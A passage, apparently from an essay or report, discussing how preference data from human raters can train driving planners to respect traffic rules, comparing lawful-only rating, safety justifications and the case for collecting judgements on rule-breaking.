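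Showing raters only lawful driving is a weaker safeguard. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), labellers chose, for example, between a legal overtake and staying behind a slow car. This keeps approval of illegal driving out of the data, but the Bradley–Terry model in the stop-sign test was also trained only on lawful pairs, and it ranked the unlawful trajectory higher 60% of the time. The planner also needs the rule itself, either as a limit or inside the formula.

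Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), raters compare two clips, and the most serious safety reason that applies to the pair determines how much weight their answer gets. If either clip contains a crash, the answer gets the weight for crashes, and all lesser reasons are ignored. The training labels therefore include a ranking of safety reasons, but they still train an ordinary reward model, which can misjudge unfamiliar cases.

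Limiting preferences to lawful choices works well on the blocked street in Britain, where passing is allowed and people can say how much room the car should leave. It doesn't help in Maryland, where the only lawful choice is to wait. It can also hide mistakes in the rules. If the Reasonable Crowd's annotators had seen only trajectories that kept the required distance from the pavement, nobody would have learned that all 14 found that distance excessive. Developers therefore have a reason to collect judgements on rule-breaking too, provided they use them to propose changes to the written rules and don't add them directly to the planner's reward.
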